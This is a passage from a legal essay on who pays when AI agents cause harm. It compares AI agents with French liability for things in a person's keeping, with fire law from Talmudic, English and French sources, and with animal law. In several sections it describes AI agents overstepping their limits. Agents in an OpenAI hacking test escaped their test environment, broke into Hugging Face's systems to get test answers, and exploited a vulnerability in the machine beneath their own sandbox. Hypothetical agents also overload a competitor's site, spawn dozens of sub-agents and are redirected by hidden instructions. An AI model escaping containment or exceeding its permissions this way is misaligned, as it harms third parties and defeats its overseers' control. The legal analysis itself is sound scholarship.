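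French judges later applied the split to exploding fizzy-drink bottles and imploding television sets, but they mostly confined it to things with a dangerous energy of their own. In 2003 the Cour de cassation rejected a claim by the family of a dead smoker, who had argued that the tobacco company was the keeper of the structure of its cigarettes. The court held that the harm came from the smoker's own act of smoking them.

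Product liability law, which France adopted in 1998, now covers most of the cases that the split was used to decide. The Cour de cassation (2018) ruled on a claim against Enedis, the company that runs most of the French electricity grid, over damage to property used for work. It held that a victim who sues a producer as keeper, after the product has gone on the market, is necessarily complaining of a safety defect, so product liability law applies instead. Bakouche (2018) reports in *Dommage causé à un bien destiné à l'usage professionnel* that the claimants had missed product liability law's three-year deadline and lost. Leduc cites a 2022 decision to the same effect.

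In theory, Goldman's distinction still makes the manufacturer the keeper of the product's structure, but victims can no longer sue it on that ground once it has put the product on the market.

### Italy, Belgium and Germany

Article 2051 of the Italian Civil Code makes people liable for damage from things in their custody unless they prove *caso fortuito*, meaning an unforeseeable outside cause. Italian lawyers argued for decades about whether this was strict liability or only a presumption of carelessness, until the joint chambers of the Court of Cassation settled on strict liability in 2022. Courts apply the rule routinely, often in cases about potholes. Italian courts also divide custody, in a more workable way than French courts do. When a flat floods the one below, the landlord has custody of the walls and the pipes inside them, while the tenant has custody of the washing machine. Judges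 only need to know which of the two could have reached the part that failed, so they don't need a theory of the flat's behaviour.

Belgium's new article 6.16, described in Thiry's *La responsabilité du fait des choses au sens large*, makes the keeper of a tangible thing liable without fault for damage caused by a defect in it. The keeper is whoever has direction and control of the thing without being under someone else's orders, and the law presumes that this is the owner. The word "tangible" excludes an AI agent that exists only as software.

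German law has no general rule of this kind. A victim normally has to prove fault, and strict liability exists only where a statute creates it, as for cars. In 1971 the Federal Court of Justice refused to extend those statutes to cover a burst water main, and the legislature extended them itself a few years later. Given that precedent, German courts are unlikely to create strict liability for AI agents, but they do help victims by imposing demanding duties of care on anyone who creates a source of danger.

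### Whether software is a thing

The French article does not contain the word "tangible". A robot is clearly a thing, and Leduc accepts that whoever has the use, direction and control of a robot is its keeper. There is serious doubt about whether the rule extends to an AI agent without a body.

Those who think the rule on things in a person's keeping covers software can point out that judges have refused to narrow it before. Delebecque recalls in *La responsabilité du fait des choses* that they rejected every distinction scholars proposed, including one that would have limited the rule to dangerous things. Scholars who disagree argue that judges developed the doctrine for objects that occupy space, such as a lorry that hits someone or a bottle that bursts. It is not clear what the equivalent is for a program that sends an email. The justice ministry's 2017 reform draft and the Senate's 2020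 draft support the sceptics, since both would have limited the rule to tangible things, but neither has become law.

This matters because the keeper rule covers kinds of loss that product liability law leaves out. Leduc explains that French law in principle compensates every kind of harm in full, including purely financial loss and purely emotional harm. Software without a body mostly causes these kinds of harm, and Leduc worries that its victims will be worse off than people injured by robots.

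Hugging Face would gain the most if software counted as a thing. OpenAI both built and ran the agents, so there would be no need to divide the keeping. The bar on suing producers applies only after release, and OpenAI was still testing its models internally. OpenAI could argue that it had lost control of the agents, as Franck had lost control of the car, but another person took the car and became its keeper, and nobody took over the agents. The alerts in May and June would also make it hard for OpenAI to argue that the breach was unforeseeable.

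Fowler could not use the rule against OpenAI, because French law requires people who have a contract to sue on it. Shambaugh would probably fail too, since French courts send most complaints about reputation to the press law of 1881. Leduc describes a claim under that law by an insurance company whose name Google's search box had completed with the French word for "crook". The Cour de cassation rejected the claim in 2013 because the suggestion came from an automatic process with partly random results, and so did not express any intention of Google's. In 2026 the Munich court reached the opposite result in a case about a rather similar search box.

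### Who directs the agent

Suppose software does count, and an estate agency in Lille uses an AI agent to collect rental listings. One night a competitor's site is slow, so the agent opens thousands of connections to speed things up and knocks the site offline for a day. The developer controls the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. The estate agency controls the prompts, the permissions and the supervision.

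The Cour d'appel de Paris' *Comment réparer les préjudices économiques résultant de l'usage d'un système d'IA* (2025), a practice sheet for lawyers, suggests applying Goldman's split to AI. The provider would be the keeper of the system's structure, and the professional who deploys it would be the keeper of its behaviour. The think tank Le Club des juristes (2024) reports a different proposal, in which the hardware maker keeps the structure and the software developer keeps the behaviour, meaning the algorithm. A company that develops software would therefore be the keeper of the structure under the first proposal and of the behaviour under the second.

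Goldman could separate an oxygen cylinder's behaviour from its structure because what it does in ordinary use depends on the person who lifts, rolls or drops it. The separation is harder to make for an AI agent, because much of what it does comes from its weights. The thousands of connections in Lille were clearly behaviour, but they probably also reflect how the developer trained the model to deal with obstacles. Goldman's question about the source of the accident therefore has two correct answers there. The Italian question about who could have reached the failed part also leads to both companies, but it at least identifies something specific that each could have done. The estate agency could have capped the number of requests, and the developer could have trained the model to back off.

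The estate agency set the agent's goal, chose its permissions and could have switched it off, which is at least as much direction as a toddler has over a stick while falling. The agency might still object that the agent picked the step that did the damage. A practitioners' book from Éditions ENI raises this doubt about operators who have no influence over a system's code or training, and considers holding the designer liable instead, as keeper of the structure. The Quebec article *La responsabilité civile du fait des agents autonomes* quotes a scholar who finds it awkward to treat a robot that decides without human control as anyone's simple tool. The difficulty is real, but French courts have never required a keeper to choose each movement of the thing, and the ENI book accepts that technical incompetence is no excuse.

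A stronger reason to treat the estate agency as keeper of the whole agent is that, under Goldman's split, a court could excuse the agency on the ground that the fault lay in the structure. The competitor would then have to sue the developer and prove that it was careless, because the 2018 ruling protects the developer from claims under article 1242 and product liability law would not cover a lost day's trade. The split helped the victims in 1956 because it led them to a manufacturer they could sue, but it would make the competitor's claim harder.

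The split makes more sense as a way of sharing the cost afterwards. French law lets a victim recover everything from any one of several liable people, who then settle up among themselves. According to Leduc, they usually share in proportion to their faults if both were at fault, and equally if neither was. Someone who paid without being at fault can usually recover the whole sum from someone who was. *Rupture de l'élastique de la nacelle d'un manège forain* (Kahn, 2026) reports a February 2026 case in which the elastic holding the gondola of a fairground ride snapped, and the ride's operator recovered everything from the elastic's producer. An estate agency that compensated its competitor for a loss caused by a defective model would want to do the same, but it would probably need to prove the developer's fault or rely on their contract, because the loss was purely financial.

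### What counts as abnormal

French courts usually also require the victim to prove that the thing's position, condition or behaviour was abnormal, unless it was moving and hit them. Le Club des juristes thinks this will be hard to prove for AI because the algorithms are so complex. Leduc objects that AI systems make mistakes even when they are working normally, so the mistake that harmed the victim may not have been abnormal. On that view, a claim over the file-tidying agent's one error in 10,000 tasks would fail under this rule as well as under the law on defects.

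French courts have often been more generous than that. In a 2005 case, a man had been injured by a glass door that broke, and the Cour de cassation inferred from the breakage that the door was fragile and therefore abnormal, without asking how often such doors break. If judges treated the agent the same way, deleting wedding photographs instead of sorting receipts would be abnormal whatever the overall error rate, and all 100 of the day's victims could recover. If they compared error rates, the rule would add little to product liability law. Most of the rule's value for victims of AI agents depends on this choice, and no French court has yet made it.

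### When the vendor changes the model

L'Oxygène liquide could not alter its cylinder once the carrier had it. The developer, however, runs the model on its own servers and can replace it overnight, and the estate agency in Lille may find out only when its AI agent starts behaving differently. Under the test in *Franck*, the developer therefore has a far weaker claim to have given up control than the oxygen company had. If the estate agency had downloaded the weights and run them on its own computers, the developer could no longer alter that copy, and the estate agency would be the keeper of both the structure and the behaviour.

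But the 2018 ruling does not depend on how much control a producer retains, so a victim still could not sue the developer as keeper of a product already on the market. Remote updates will fall under the new European directive and its rule on software that the manufacturer still controls. Leduc adds that an update counts as a new product, and restarts the ten-year limit on claims, if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee. The directive helps the family in Lyon whose photographs were deleted, but it does not cover the competitor in Lille, a company with a purely financial loss. The competitor would still have to sue the estate agency as keeper, over a change that the agency neither made nor could refuse.

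## Fire

A farmer who burns off stubble chooses when and where to start the fire, but much of what happens next depends on the wind. For well over two thousand years, lawmakers have made rules about what such a farmer owes the neighbours. These rules are the oldest legal model of a force that a person starts and then no longer controls.

In the Book of Exodus, whoever lights a fire has to pay if it catches in thorns and consumes somebody else's grain. The rabbis of the Talmud, the central collection of Jewish legal debate, built a detailed body of law on that verse in the tractate *Bava Kamma*. The tractate opens with four root categories of damage: the ox, the pit, fire, and *maveh*, which one rabbi took to mean animals that eat other people's crops and another took to mean human beings (*Bava Kamma 2*, translated by the Talmud study organisation Hadran).

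Fire differs from the others because "another force" takes part in the damage, according to *Bava Kamma 3b* on Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts. The wind carries the fire, but the fire's owner still has to guard it. If somebody leaves a stone or a knife on a roof and an ordinary wind blows it off, the rabbis class the damage it does on the way down as fire, even though nothing burns.

### Arrows or property

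Rabbi Yohanan and Resh Lakish, who taught in Galilee in the third century, disagreed about why a person who lights a fire should pay for the damage. Yohanan compared the fire to the person's arrows, whose effects are the archer's doing however far they fly. Resh Lakish compared it to the person's property, such as an ox. In Hadran's *Bava Kamma 22*, Resh Lakish objects that an arrow flies by the archer's own force, whereas a fire needs the wind, and Yohanan answers that property has substance and fire has none. French sceptics now make a similar argument about software.

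In modern terms, Yohanan had a theory of attribution, in which the burning is the person's own act. According to a commentary from Yeshivat Har Etzion, an Israeli religious academy, Resh Lakish had a theory of liability for something badly guarded.

In Sefaria's *Bava Kamma 23a*, the rabbis conclude that Yohanan also accepted the property theory, as a second ground for liability. The dispute therefore matters only when a fire injures people. If the fire is treated as an arrow, the person who lit it owes a burned victim the damage itself plus four further payments, for pain, medical costs, lost earnings and humiliation. If it is treated only as property, they owe just the damage, as the owner of an ox that injures someone does.

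The arrow theory can also make a person criminally liable for a fire. In one passage, a person who set fire to a stack of grain with a slave tied to it did not have to pay for the stack, because the death penalty replaced the lighter penalty. This makes sense if the fire counts as the person's arrow. But an owner was not a murderer if their ox killed someone, so Resh Lakish had to read the passage as being about a person who set the slave alight directly.

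The two theories lead to different lawsuits over an AI agent. Under the arrow theory, OpenAI itself broke into Hugging Face when its agents attacked, while under the property theory, OpenAI failed to guard its agents properly. LASST's claim under California's anti-hacking law needs something like the arrow theory, but an ordinary negligence claim needs only the property theory.

### Wind and fences

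In rabbinic law, a person who lights a fire has to allow for an ordinary wind but not for an unusual one. Hadran's *Bava Kamma 60* discusses someone who fans a flame that their breath and the usual wind could not have spread. If an unusual wind then spreads it, that person owes nothing, because nobody could have expected such a wind.

According to Hadran's *Bava Kamma 61*, the person who lit a fire is exempt from liability if it crossed a public road, a river or a fence four cubits (about two metres) high. Some rabbis also set a maximum distance of 16 or 50 cubits. Rabbi Shimon held instead that the distance depends on the fire, and this became the law. Later rabbis took him to mean the height of the flames, so taller flames require a wider gap. One text extends liability to a hundred *mil*, or roughly a hundred kilometres, for a low flame with plenty of wood in its path.

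Abaye, a fourth-century rabbi, considered a fence that stops a fire but then collapses for an unrelated reason, letting the flames reach the next courtyard. The fire no longer counted as the arrows of the person who lit it once the fence had stopped it. But that person is still liable if they could have rebuilt the fence in time and did not, as they would be for an ox they failed to hold back.

A competent adult who accepts fire from someone else becomes liable for it in the giver's place. Someone who gives a child a glowing coal is not liable in a human court, because coals usually go out, but remains answerable to Heaven. Resh Lakish and Yohanan disagreed about giving a child an open flame. Resh Lakish held the giver liable because the harm was obvious. Yohanan did not, unless the giver had also supplied the wood, the kindling and a lamp.

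### How English law became milder

In *Beaulieu v Finglam* (1401), the claimant relied on the custom of the realm that everybody must keep their own fire safely. Judge Markham thought that householders were liable even for fires their guests caused, such as when a guest's candle fell into the straw and burned down the house next door. In his view, they could escape liability only if an outsider had set the fire against their will. Counsel protested that the defendant would be ruined, because twenty other neighbours could bring the same claim. Chief Justice Thirning replied that it was better for the defendant to be ruined than for the law to change on his account.

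Judges still disagree about how strict this was. In *Mason v Levy Autoparts of England Ltd* (1967), Mr Justice McKenna thought that people had to pay for the damage from any fire that escaped from their land unless they could prove a stranger or an act of God was responsible. UK Human Rights Blog's *Why is the Law of Fire like a student fridge?* (2012) summarises a more recent view, that the custom covered only fires somebody had lit on purpose.

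Parliament relaxed the rule in 1707, and again in the Fires Prevention (Metropolis) Act 1774. Section 86 bars any claim against a person on whose property a fire "shall accidentally begin". Despite the Act's title, the judges in *Richards v Easto* (1846) applied the section to the whole country. A year later, in *Filliter v Phippard*, a landowner who had deliberately lit a fire and carelessly let it spread tried to rely on the section. The court rejected this defence, holding that a fire is accidental only if it starts by pure chance or nobody can trace its cause, so neighbours could still sue for negligence. *Fire Damage to Property and the Non-negligent Defendant* (Elleray, 2016) quotes Lord Justice Ward, who supposed that Parliament had simply wanted neighbours to prove carelessness instead of having judges presume it.

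A fire can also start by accident and then spread through negligence. In *Musgrove v Pandelis* (1919), a car's carburettor caught fire while a servant was starting the engine. The fire would have burned out harmlessly if he had turned off the petrol tap at once, but he delayed. The flames reached the rooms above the garage, and the court held the car's owner liable.

The modern position comes from the Court of Appeal's *Gore v Stannard (trading as Wyvern Tyres)* (2012), which most lawyers call *Stannard v Gore*. Faulty wiring started a fire at Stannard's tyre business, and the fire, fed by the tyres, destroyed Gore's double-glazing unit next door. Gore could not prove negligence, but the trial judge held Stannard liable under *Rylands v Fletcher*, which imposes liability without fault for dangerous things that escape from land. The Court of Appeal reversed the decision because only the fire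 had escaped, not the tyres, so Gore recovered nothing. It also held that tyres are not exceptionally dangerous and that storing them is ordinary for a tyre business. Lord Justice Ward advised people to insure their own premises against fire.

### The French exception

France made a similar change much faster. In 1920 the Cour de cassation held a railway company liable, as keeper, for a fire that had spread from barrels of resin stored at Bordeaux. Insurers were alarmed, and Parliament passed a law on 7 November 1922 that became the second paragraph of what is now article 1242. Under that paragraph, a person who holds a building or goods in which a fire starts is liable to third parties only if the third parties prove fault. Because the paragraph begins with "however", French lawyers concluded that Parliament had accepted the general rule of liability for things, eight years before *Jand'heur*.

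French judges have not let claimants get round the exception. In the Cour de cassation's *Cass 3. 15 nov. 1978* (1978), they refused to treat a spreading fire as a nuisance between neighbours, which would have avoided the need to prove fault. According to the government's explanation in the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° CL829* (2021), if a fire starts in a flat whose owner was not at fault, the owner's insurer pays nothing to other people, including firefighters. Warsmann (2025), in *Proposition de loi portant abrogation du deuxième alinéa de l'article 1242*, a bill in the National Assembly, proposed repealing the exception. The bill cites the Cour de cassation's complaint, in its report for 2005, that the exception complicates the law and causes a great deal of litigation.

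Insurance is a large part of the reason both countries went easier on fire when the French, at least, were making keepers of other things pay without fault. The medieval rule dates from before people could insure their houses. Once they could, it was cheaper for each household to insure its own home than to sue the neighbours. *Insurance between neighbours*, an academic article on *Stannard*, argues that judges cannot sensibly discuss who should bear a risk without considering whether the victim could insure against it. Another reason was that liability could ruin a householder, since one candle could burn a whole street. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone gave a third, that careless householders lose their own houses first and that this is punishment enough.

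These arguments are weaker for AI agents. A runaway agent does not usually harm its owner first, although OpenAI's agents did read the company's own secrets. Neighbours expose each other to much the same risk of fire, so it is roughly fair for each to insure their own house, but Hugging Face was not running hacking tests that might have spread to OpenAI.

### Software that spreads

Writers on AI liability discuss animals and employees far more often than fire, and the English and French statutes are clearly about actual fires. Applying fire law to software is therefore my own reasoning, which no court is bound to follow. But one early self-spreading program behaved much like a fire.

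On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. Morris did not want it to slow the machines down, so it checked whether each computer already had a copy. But administrators could have blocked the program with a false "yes", so Morris made it copy itself one time in seven even when the answer was yes. This was far too often, and computers at universities and military sites crashed. Morris and a friend sent out instructions for stopping the program, but the instructions arrived too late because the network was clogged. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the appeal judges upheld Morris's conviction because he had meant to enter the computers without permission, and the prosecution did not have to show that he had meant to cause damage.

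Suppose a freight company in Rotterdam tells an AI agent to chase unpaid invoices. The agent starts forty more agents, and one of them locks a customer out of the customer's own accounts. A fire that spreads through three haystacks is still one fire, and whoever lit it is liable for the third haystack. If the law treated the agents like fire, the company could not avoid liability by blaming the one agent, and the customer would not have to work out which of the forty did it. The position would change if a contractor took over one of the agents and gave it new instructions, because the contractor would then resemble the competent adult who accepts a flame.

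For an agent that can copy itself, Rabbi Shimon's rule is more useful than a fixed fence, because precautions should grow with the distance the copies could travel. Badly secured servers and leaked passwords, which would help copies spread, are found nearly everywhere on the internet. An agent that can't copy itself or start other agents needs fewer precautions.

*Goldman v Hargrave* (1967) could guide how the law treats agents that keep running after their task has ended. Lightning set fire to a tall tree in Western Australia. The landowner cut it down, then left it to burn out instead of dousing it with water. A few days later the wind rose and the fire spread to the neighbours. The judges held the landowner liable for failing to put out the fire, though he had not started it, and measured his duty by what he could afford to do. On the same reasoning, the Rotterdam company would have a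 duty to shut down its forty agents once the invoices were paid. A hosting company that found a stranger's agent copying itself across its servers could also have a duty to act, even though it had not launched the agent.

### Hugging Face as a fire

OpenAI's test was like a fire lit deliberately on the owner's premises, behind a fence. Under Rabbi Shimon's rule, liability depends on whether the fence was high enough for that particular fire. The risk was high because this was a hacking test with reduced safeguards. Staff had also seen an agent reach the internet in May, a warning that containment could fail.

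OpenAI's best defence would be that the attack was like a fire spread by an unusual wind. Axios reports that in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. If it happened at three companies, it was probably not very unusual. OpenAI could fairly reply that it did not know this in July, but a laboratory that runs the same kind of test today could not say the same.

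The rabbis' rule on hidden goods would not help OpenAI much. Most rabbis excused a person whose fire burned a haystack from paying for a purse hidden inside it, but not a person who burned down a house from paying for its contents, because people normally keep their belongings in houses. Companies likewise normally keep private code and passwords on their servers.

English fire law would add little to an ordinary negligence claim. A deliberate fire is not accidental, so OpenAI could not use the 1774 Act, and Hugging Face would still have to prove carelessness. *Stannard* might help OpenAI resist strict liability, because it could argue that its models, like the tyres in that case, stayed where they were and only their commands travelled. Hugging Face could answer that the agents ran their own code on its servers. In France, comparing the agents to fire would hurt Hugging Face's claim, because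 the rule on spreading fire requires proof of fault, whereas the general keeper rule, which would apply if software is a thing, does not.

MJ Rathbun also resembles a fire that somebody lit and left unattended, and under this model it would not matter that its owner never asked for the article. But Shambaugh's injury was to his reputation, and even Yohanan's payment for humiliation would not cover it, because the rabbis exempted people who shame others with words alone. Fire law does not apply to the egg purchase in Fowler's case, because nothing spread.

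### Where the comparison fails

A two-metre fence is a sensible legal standard for fire because fire does not search for a way through. According to Axios, on 19 July, eight days after the break-in began, OpenAI's agents identified a recently disclosed vulnerability in a Linux machine underneath their own test environment. No fixed specification would be enough against agents that can do this. A court would need to ask how well the barrier would resist someone trying to get through it, as people do when they judge a prison wall or a bank vault.

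A fire also has no goal. It spreads where there is fuel and stops when the fuel runs out, so a fire officer can predict its path from the wind and the terrain. OpenAI's agents went to Hugging Face for test answers that most of them did not need. To predict that, OpenAI needed to know what its agents were trying to achieve as well as which systems they could reach.

Finally, the old rules on fire don't cover what an AI developer owes, because fire has no manufacturer. A fire burns the same way whoever lights it, so the rabbis could decide between the person who brought the flame and the person who brought the wood without asking who had made the flame. In the Rotterdam example, the developer's training affects whether the agent locks customers out at all, and the freight company may have had no way to check.

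## Animals

Animals are a closer model for AI agents than fire is, because animals also look for ways past obstacles. A fire spreads wherever there is fuel, but an animal goes after something it wants, and an ox that smells a neighbour's barley may lean on the fence until a rail breaks. Laws on animals date back at least to Hammurabi, who ruled Babylon in the eighteenth century BC. Under his laws, an owner who had received no warning about an ox did not have to pay if it gored a passer-by to death. But if officials had told the owner that the ox was a gorer, and the owner had neither padded its horns nor tied it up, the owner owed half a mina of silver.

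### Surrender or pay

Roman lawyers held that an animal cannot do wrong because it is "deficient in reason", in the words of *The Digest or Pandects* (Scott, 1932), an English translation of the Emperor Justinian's collection of legal writing. The victim therefore did not have to prove that any person had done wrong. Under a rule from the Twelve Tables, Rome's first written laws, the owner had to pay for the damage or hand over the animal. Owners would hand over an animal if the damage was greater than its value.

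The Roman rule on harm done by animals applied only when an animal behaved against its nature, for example when a horse kicked somebody who was patting it. If somebody had hurt the horse first, that person was liable instead. People now provoke AI agents in a similar way, by hiding instructions in a web page or an email that the agent will read. Under the Roman rule, the victim would have a claim against whoever hid the instructions. Roman law also had an ordinary rule about carelessness, under which a person leading a vicious dog was liable if it broke away and somebody else could have held it better, or if the dog should not have been in that place.

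The Roman rule did not cover wild animals. If a bear escaped, its keeper stopped being its owner and the victim could not sue, although a separate edict penalised people who kept bears or lions beside a public road. Modern codes mostly do the opposite. In France and Spain, the person who owns or uses an animal is liable for the damage it does even after it has strayed or escaped. The Roman treatment of bears would be a bad rule for AI agents, because owners could end their liability by losing control of them.

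Handing over the offender does not work well with software either. A Roman owner who handed over an ox lost it, but the owner of an AI agent could hand over a copy and keep the agent. If the owner had to give up the whole model, OpenAI would pay almost any claim to avoid it. A small business that rents its agent owns only the instructions it wrote and whatever notes the agent saved, so it could hand those over and owe nothing more.

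Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, finds the same difficulty with punishing AI agents. Punishing one copy doesn't stop the user from opening a new chat and starting again, and punishing the whole model also punishes every copy that did nothing wrong.

In Roman law, a claim for harm done by an animal lapsed if the animal died before the parties had fixed the issue for trial. Applied to software, this rule would encourage owners to delete the agent, and the evidence with it. An owner who falsely denied in court that the animal was theirs lost the choice of surrendering it instead of paying, and had to pay in full. This second rule would suit agents whose owners hide, though the victim would first need to get the owner into court.

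### The ox that gores

Under the Book of Exodus, if an ox unexpectedly gores a neighbour's ox to death, the two owners sell the live ox and split the money. If the owner of the ox that gored knew it had a history of goring and did not keep it in, that owner has to replace the dead ox.

The rabbis turned this into a general rule. The owner of a first-time gorer pays half the damage, up to the value of the ox, while the owner of a known gorer pays in full. According to the Mishnah, the code of about 200 AD on which the Talmud is a commentary, an ox became a known gorer after witnesses had testified about it on three days.

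Suppose an ox worth 30 causes damage of 100. If this is the first time the ox has gored, the victim gets half the damage, capped at the value of the ox, which comes to 30. If the ox is a known gorer, the victim gets the full 100. The table adds a more valuable ox and the Roman rule.

| Who pays for damage of 100 | Ox worth 30 | Ox worth 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Rabbinic law, first-time gorer | 30 | 50 |
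| Rabbinic law, known gorer | 100 | 100 |
| Roman law | 30 (the owner hands over the ox) | 100 (the owner pays) |

The rabbis disagreed about what the half payment was for. Rav Pappa thought that people could not assume an ordinary ox was safe, so its owner owed full damages, but Scripture had excused half. Rav Huna, the son of Rav Yehoshua, thought that an ordinary ox was safe, so its owner owed nothing and the half was a fine to encourage better guarding. The law followed Rav Huna. Since rabbinic courts did not impose fines on people who confessed, an owner who admitted a first goring paid nothing. A similar rule for AI would give companies a strong incentive to report first incidents, but would leave the victims of those incidents uncompensated.

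The rabbis treated goring as an exception. If an ox ate or trampled a neighbour's crops on the neighbour's land, its owner paid in full even the first time, because oxen normally eat and walk. Roman law did roughly the reverse and reserved its special action for behaviour against an animal's nature. The difference matters for the file-tidying agent described earlier, which deletes the wrong file once in 10,000 tasks. Its developer expects those errors, so the rabbis' rule on eating would make somebody pay for every one. An unexpected act, such as attacking a stranger's servers, is closer to goring.

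A half payment for the first incident and full payment afterwards is a promising rule for AI agents, because the first victim gets something and the owner has a strong reason to act on a warning. But the cap would have to change. If it were the value of the user's ownership share in the agent, a business that rents an agent for £20 a month would owe almost nothing until the agent had caused harm three times.

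### Wild animals and tame ones

The Mishnah treats wolves, lions, bears, leopards and snakes as known to be dangerous from the start. One rabbi made an exception for tamed animals other than snakes. English judges later divided animals by species in much the same way.

A keeper of a wild animal was liable for the harm it did, whatever precautions the keeper had taken. The keeper of a tame animal was liable without fault only if the keeper knew that particular animal had a vicious tendency. Mulheron's textbook chapter *Liability for animals* (2016) gives the example of a visitor to London Zoo who was feeding an apple to a camel when it bit and crushed his hand. The visitor lost because experts testified that camels are domestic animals everywhere in the world, and the zoo did not know that this one was dangerous.

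Parliament replaced these rules with the *Animals Act 1971*. A dangerous species is one that people in the British Isles do not commonly domesticate and whose adults are likely to cause severe damage unless restrained. The keeper of such an animal is liable for any damage it causes, unless one of a few defences applies, such as that the victim accepted the risk. For other animals, the keeper is liable even without being at fault if three conditions hold.

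1. The damage was of a kind that the animal was likely to cause unless restrained, or was likely to be severe if it happened.
2. That likelihood came from characteristics not normally found in the species, or found in it only at particular times or in particular circumstances.
3. The keeper knew of those characteristics.

The House of Lords considered the second condition in *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003). One night in August 1996, Hossein Mirvahedy was driving home from work in Devon when a horse ran into his car, seriously injuring him. The horse belonged to Andrew and Susan Henley. Something that was never identified had terrified it and two others so badly that they pushed over an electric fence and a wooden one and bolted towards the main road.

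The trial judge rejected Mirvahedy's claim that the Henleys had fenced the field carelessly, which left only his claim under the Act. Bolting is normal for a frightened horse, and the Henleys argued that they were therefore not liable. The House of Lords rejected this argument by three to two. It held the Henleys liable because horses normally bolt only in particular circumstances, such as when something frightens them.

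Lord Nicholls, in the majority, accepted that there were policy arguments on both sides. One was that people who choose to keep an animal that can be dangerous know the risk and should perhaps bear it. The other was that everyone has to put up with the ordinary risks of animals that are common in the country. He thought Parliament had already chosen between these arguments, though in obscure language.

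Judges have complained about the section ever since. One judge Mulheron quotes called its drafting "grotesque", and others worry that almost anything an animal does is normal for it in some circumstances. In a recent riding accident case, the judge reviewed fifty years of this criticism in a judgment that Civil Litigation Brief's *Proving Things 256* (2025) reproduces.

### Pets and working animals

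American courts have kept the older structure. Section 22 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, makes the owner or possessor of a wild animal strictly liable for physical harm. Section 23 does the same for any other animal if its owner knows, or has reason to know, that it has dangerous tendencies abnormal for its category, and the harm results from those tendencies. An owner can have reason to know before the dog has bitten anyone, for example if it has lunged at several postmen, so the common saying that every dog gets one free bite is misleading. In many states, statutes also make owners liable for a first bite.

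In German law, a keeper's liability depends on what the animal is for. Under section 833 of the Civil Code, the keeper of a pet is liable without fault if it injures somebody or damages something. The keeper of a domestic animal that serves their work or livelihood can escape liability by proving that they supervised it with proper care, or that the harm would have happened even with such care. The legislature added this exception in 1908, mainly for farmers.

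The German distinction would have odd results if it were applied to AI agents. MJ Rathbun, whose owner called it a social experiment, resembles a pet, so its owner would be strictly liable. An estate agency that used an agent to make money could avoid liability by showing that it had been careful. A rule that helped small farmers keep their horses would now protect businesses better than hobbyists, although businesses usually have more agents, more money and better access to insurance. The German rule is still useful in putting the burden of proof on the keeper, who knows how the animal was supervised.

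### Robots as animals

In 2009, three computer scientists, Enrique Schaerer, Richard Kelley and Monica Nicolescu, proposed that the law should treat robots as it treats domesticated animals. The owner of a semi-autonomous machine would be liable for supervising it negligently, so a victim would still have to prove carelessness. *Liability in Robotics* (Kelley, Schaerer and colleagues, 2010) added a distinction between dangerous and safe robots, taken from the law on dangerous dogs, and suggested that governments might ban or restrict the dangerous kind.

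Weinstock's canine framework, which he developed with Jonathan Zittrain and Josh Joseph at Harvard, rates AI agents by dangerousness and domesticity. Access to money makes an agent much more dangerous. Domesticity is how far a responsible person controls the agent. In an interview with the Harvard Gazette, Weinstock gave an example of each of the four combinations of high and low ratings.

| | Clear owner | No clear owner |
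|---|---|---|
| **Less dangerous** | Pomeranian: Air Canada's chatbot | Fox: MJ Rathbun |
| **More dangerous** | Pitbull: military AI | Wolf: an agent that empties somebody's crypto wallet |

Weinstock also describes strays, agents that somebody set going and forgot. He suggests that a bank's website could refuse any agent without the digital equivalent of a collar naming its owner, and that a shop could let agents browse but not buy. He has been studying the Charter of the Forest, an English law of 1217, for a model of how to sort animals by risk. To protect the king's deer, the charter required people who lived in the royal forests to have three claws cut from a forefoot of each dog, much as AI developers might limit what an agent can do.

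The two scales are a good way to decide what an agent should be allowed to do, but they are less useful for deciding who pays for the harm it causes. The domesticity scale combines whether the agent has an owner whom a victim can find with whether anybody can control it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had a very rich owner that had lost control of them, but for the first nine days Hugging Face could not tell whose they were. During that time, anyone who knew the facts would have classed the agents with pitbulls, while Hugging Face would have classed them with wolves.

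The Animals Act deals with ownership better than Weinstock's categories suggest. A keeper is anyone who owns or possesses the animal, and an animal can have several keepers. Someone who loses or abandons an animal remains its keeper until another person takes over. Under English law, the mother's owner also owns her young. Under rules like these, a forgotten agent would still have a keeper, and so would the agents it starts. Weinstock's real worry is that nobody could trace the connection through thousands of layers of agents. This is a problem of evidence, and it would help if each agent carried its keeper's identity, as a dog does on its collar.

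Krook proposes adapting the Act directly. The user would be the agent's keeper, and strict liability would apply if the agent belonged to a "dangerous species", for instance because it lacked safeguards or had known criminal tendencies. This would be a large change in England. CMS's *UKJT consultation*, a law firm's summary of draft guidance from a group of senior lawyers and judges, explains that whoever suffers a loss from AI usually bears it unless someone was negligent or promised a particular result.

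Krook objects that, under the proposal, a user who did not know that the agent was dangerous would not be liable. This misreads the Act. Lord Nicholls said explicitly that the keeper of a dangerous species is liable whether or not they realise it is dangerous, and that knowledge matters only for other animals. So the proposal is stronger than Krook thinks, provided that somebody can say in advance which agents count as dangerous. The simplest method would be a list, like the one Britain already has for animals under the Dangerous Wild Animals Act 1976. Mulheron expects courts to treat the species on that list as dangerous under the 1971 Act too.

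A hacking model that runs with reduced safeguards would be an obvious candidate for such a list, and OpenAI would then be liable for the Hugging Face breach however well it had contained the model. But the Act covers only death, injury, property damage and the financial losses that follow from them. It probably wouldn't cover Hugging Face's stolen data and staff time, Shambaugh's reputation or Fowler's eggs. Anyone adapting the Act for software would have to rewrite that part.

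### Objections to the analogy

Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio argued in 2018 that robots should not be treated like animals, either in moral status or in liability. In their view, rules that protect animals are no guide to how we should treat robots, because animals can suffer and robots cannot. They agree that owners and manufacturers should be liable for what robots do, but because robots are somewhat unpredictable manufactured products, not because they resemble animals. They argue that humans create a robot entirely, whereas an animal's owner trains a creature supplied by nature. They add that humans fully understand a robot's circuits and have written its software.

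John Danaher, who teaches law in Galway, replies in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Are robots like animals?* (2019). He makes three points about liability:

- **Breeding.** Domestic animals are not simply natural, because people have bred them selectively for many generations. And nobody who builds a robot starts from nothing, since they rely on parts and techniques that others developed.
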